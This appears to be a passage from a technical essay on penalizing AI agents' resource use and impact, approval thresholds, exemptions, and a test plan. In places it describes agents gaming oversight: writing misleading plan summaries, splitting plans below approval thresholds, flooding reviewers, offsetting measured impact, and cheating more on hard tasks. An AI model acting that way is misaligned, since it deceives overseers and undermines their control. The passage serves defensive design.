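The published results suggest that models do check less under such penalties. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), which also bases its penalty on success rates, reports that models learned to cut repetitive verification and became direct and confident on familiar problems. In Feng and colleagues' training, the share of reasoning steps devoted to verifying fell from 14.0 to 9.8 per cent. Accuracy on mathematics didn't fall, so many of those checks were probably unnecessary there. A mathematics test doesn't show how much harm the same habit would do when an agent handles payments.

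Tan and colleagues go further and treat everything a model writes after first reaching the correct answer as inefficient. The more rechecking that text contains, the less strongly training reinforces it. This judges a check by hindsight, because the model doesn't know its answer is correct when it decides to check it. By this standard, 98 per cent of the payment rechecks would count as waste. With a mid-sized model, the method also scored 2.3 and 2.8 points below ordinary training on the two hardest tests. A designer who uses a penalty based on difficulty should pair it with an allowance for checks that depends on how much harm an error would do.

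### Asking a person to approve expensive plans

The designer can replace the penalty on large plans with a request for human approval. If a plan would use more than, say, $100, the agent describes it to a person, and there is no penalty if the person approves. This can allow any kind of harmless action, including kinds that nobody thought of when writing the rules.

The main drawback is the time people spend on reviews. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposed actions, 200 used more than $100. Reviewing those at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours. The threshold also doesn't catch E, the careless mass email, which uses $5.

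The literature on low-impact agents suggests that an impact measure that isn't good enough to control an agent may still be good enough to rank the questions, which would help with both problems. The system lists a plan's effects from largest to smallest, and the operator reads from the top. Suppose an operator has time to review only two of the six actions. Ranking by resource use puts F and the harmless reservation in the top two and the email last, while ranking by impact puts the email and F in the top two. The measure only has to put the worst effects near the top, so fairly large errors in its estimates do little harm.

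A related proposal is for the agent to stop and report to a person whenever its task conflicts with its low-impact goal. An objection is that nearly every action has some side effect, so the agent would stop constantly. The agent could learn to predict the person's answers and go ahead when it is confident, but its predictions would be another proxy.

An agent could exploit the approval step by describing its plans too favourably, splitting them into pieces that fall below the threshold, or asking so often that people stop reading. The operator can have separate software write the summary from the commands the agent intends to run, and can combine related plans before applying the threshold. The operator can also slip a bad plan into the queue occasionally to check whether reviewers still catch it.

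### Measuring impact directly

The most thorough change is to return to Armstrong and Levinstein's original objective and penalize impact itself. If the designer could penalize the six actions by h instead of c, the email's threshold would be 0.05 and F's about 0.44. The lowest threshold among the harmless actions would be 15, for the reservation. Any penalty strength between about 0.44 and 15 would stop both harmful actions and allow the other four, which no adjustment to a resource penalty achieves here.

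But nobody can measure h directly, so the agent would have to forecast it. If it put the email's harm at $20 instead of $2,000, the email's threshold would rise to 5 and the agent would send it at λ = 1. The designer also has to choose a baseline and a way to compare two possible worlds.

Agents can also exploit direct measures. An agent that cures cancer might cause other deaths to keep the overall death rate where it would have been without the cure. Almost any action eventually changes the weather, so if a measure counts every later change, deliberately causing a hurricane might score no worse than taking a walk. Each of two agents could conclude that it has no impact because the other would do the task anyway. Some of these problems have partial solutions, such as penalizing the two agents jointly by comparing the world with one in which neither acts. Others, such as telling a cure's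 intended results from its unintended ones, seem to require a judgement about what people want.

A designer can get part of the benefit by counting a few easily measured outside effects, such as emails sent, live records deleted or bookings held. If the careless email goes to 4,000 customers and each recipient counts as 50 cents, the penalty is $2,000, which matches the harm. The agent might instead post the message on a public page, which the list doesn't count, so designers would have to keep adding to the list. They wanted a general measure of impact to avoid this problem, but even a short list covers more than a resource penalty does.

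### The six actions under the revised penalty

Suppose the designer charges nothing for B, counts C as $40, and gives D a free allowance of $400. The other charges stay the same.

| Action | Old c ($) | New c ($) | Old blocking threshold | New blocking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: small code fix | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B: isolated search | 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | None |
| C: refundable reservation | 2,000 | 40 | 0.15 | 7.5 |
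| D: extra checks | 400 | 0 | 0.3 | None |
| E: careless mass email | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| F: buying up scarce capacity | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

The redesign widens the range of λ that stops F and allows A to D from 0.133–0.15 to 0.133–7.5. A $40 mistake about the value of the reservation, which could have closed the old range, now moves the upper end only to 6.5 or 8.5. A designer who chose λ = 1 could be wrong by a factor of seven in either direction and still be within the range.

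The email still passes at any λ below 20. Above 20, the penalty blocks the email but also blocks the code fix and the reservation. The four harmless actions are worth $1,085 in total, and the email does $1,900 more harm than good, so an agent that takes all five actions leaves the world $815 worse off than an agent that does nothing. The revised penalty therefore needs another safeguard against the email, such as an added penalty per recipient or human approval.

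The revised charges also track harm better for the other five actions, raising R² from 0.64 to above 0.99. But this result overstates how good the new charges are, because whoever set them already knew how much harm each action did.

### What the exemptions cost

Designers choose resource use as a proxy because they can measure it without judging impact, but every exemption requires some of that judgement. To exempt B from the penalty, the designer has to decide that the search is isolated and its result is safe to use, and to count C as $40, they have to decide that no other customer needed the reservation. By the time they have written all the exemptions, they have estimated h for most of the resource-heavy actions the agent is likely to take.

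Judging classes of actions is still less work than measuring impact directly, because one judgement can cover many actions. An operator who has verified one machine can use it for hundreds of searches. The risk is that an agent choosing among many plans will tend to find harmful ones that fit the definition of the class. The operator therefore has to judge a class by the worst action that would qualify, rather than by a typical one.

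Software can apply the rules, but writing them precisely is hard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which language models translated plain instructions into a formal planning language. Only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations kept the original meaning. An operator who has a model turn "refundable bookings are exempt" into code should test the code on difficult cases, such as a refund paid in vouchers.

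Exemptions should be added sparingly because these judgements take effort. Correcting the penalty on refundable payments is usually worthwhile, since contracts and bank records supply most of the information. An exemption for isolated computation makes sense for an agent that does a lot of it on a machine the operator controls. For an agent that mostly does small jobs, a free allowance may be enough. An operator who can't verify a claim should leave the penalty in place, because a wrong exemption can let through an action like F, which is worse than losing some work to an unnecessary penalty.

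### A test plan for a revised penalty

1. **Write the pass marks first.** Alongside the tasks the agent must still complete, list the harmful actions it must not take. Someone who sets the marks after seeing the results will be tempted to accept whatever came out.

2. **Recalculate on paper.** Take the actions already recorded from the unpenalized agent and apply the new charges to them. Work out the share blocked, the share of value lost and the harmful actions stopped, for every λ under consideration. If no λ passes here, there is no point in running the agent.

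3. **Add one exemption at a time.** Run the agent on new tasks with no penalty, with the old penalty, and with each exemption added in turn. Otherwise a useful exemption can hide the damage from a bad one.

4. **Count the tasks that the agent completes both correctly and safely.** The number of unsafe actions blocked can be very misleading. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a safeguard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, so the figures may not hold elsewhere, but the measure is the right one for a penalty too.

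5. **Try to exploit every exemption, especially on hard tasks.** Have people and other models look for ways to pass off ordinary work as checking, split purchases or get information out of the isolated machine. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) explains why easy tasks aren't enough. Five models played three puzzle games in which they could cheat by finding a hidden solution or using a bug. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily as the puzzles got harder. An agent that respects the exemptions on easy tasks may therefore abuse them when it can't succeed honestly.

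6. **Repeat the planted-error test.** This time, include errors on easy tasks, where a penalty based on difficulty is strongest.

7. **Test stronger penalties than the one you plan to use.** If performance collapses just above the chosen λ, as the climbing robot's did above a weight of 6, choose a lower one or fix the charge that causes the collapse.

8. **Start with hard caps and keep checking.** Limit the total that can pass through each exemption. Each week, have someone review the largest exempt actions and a random sample of the rest. If an exemption's share of total resource use climbs while the agent's tasks stay the same, suspend the exemption until somebody has found out why.
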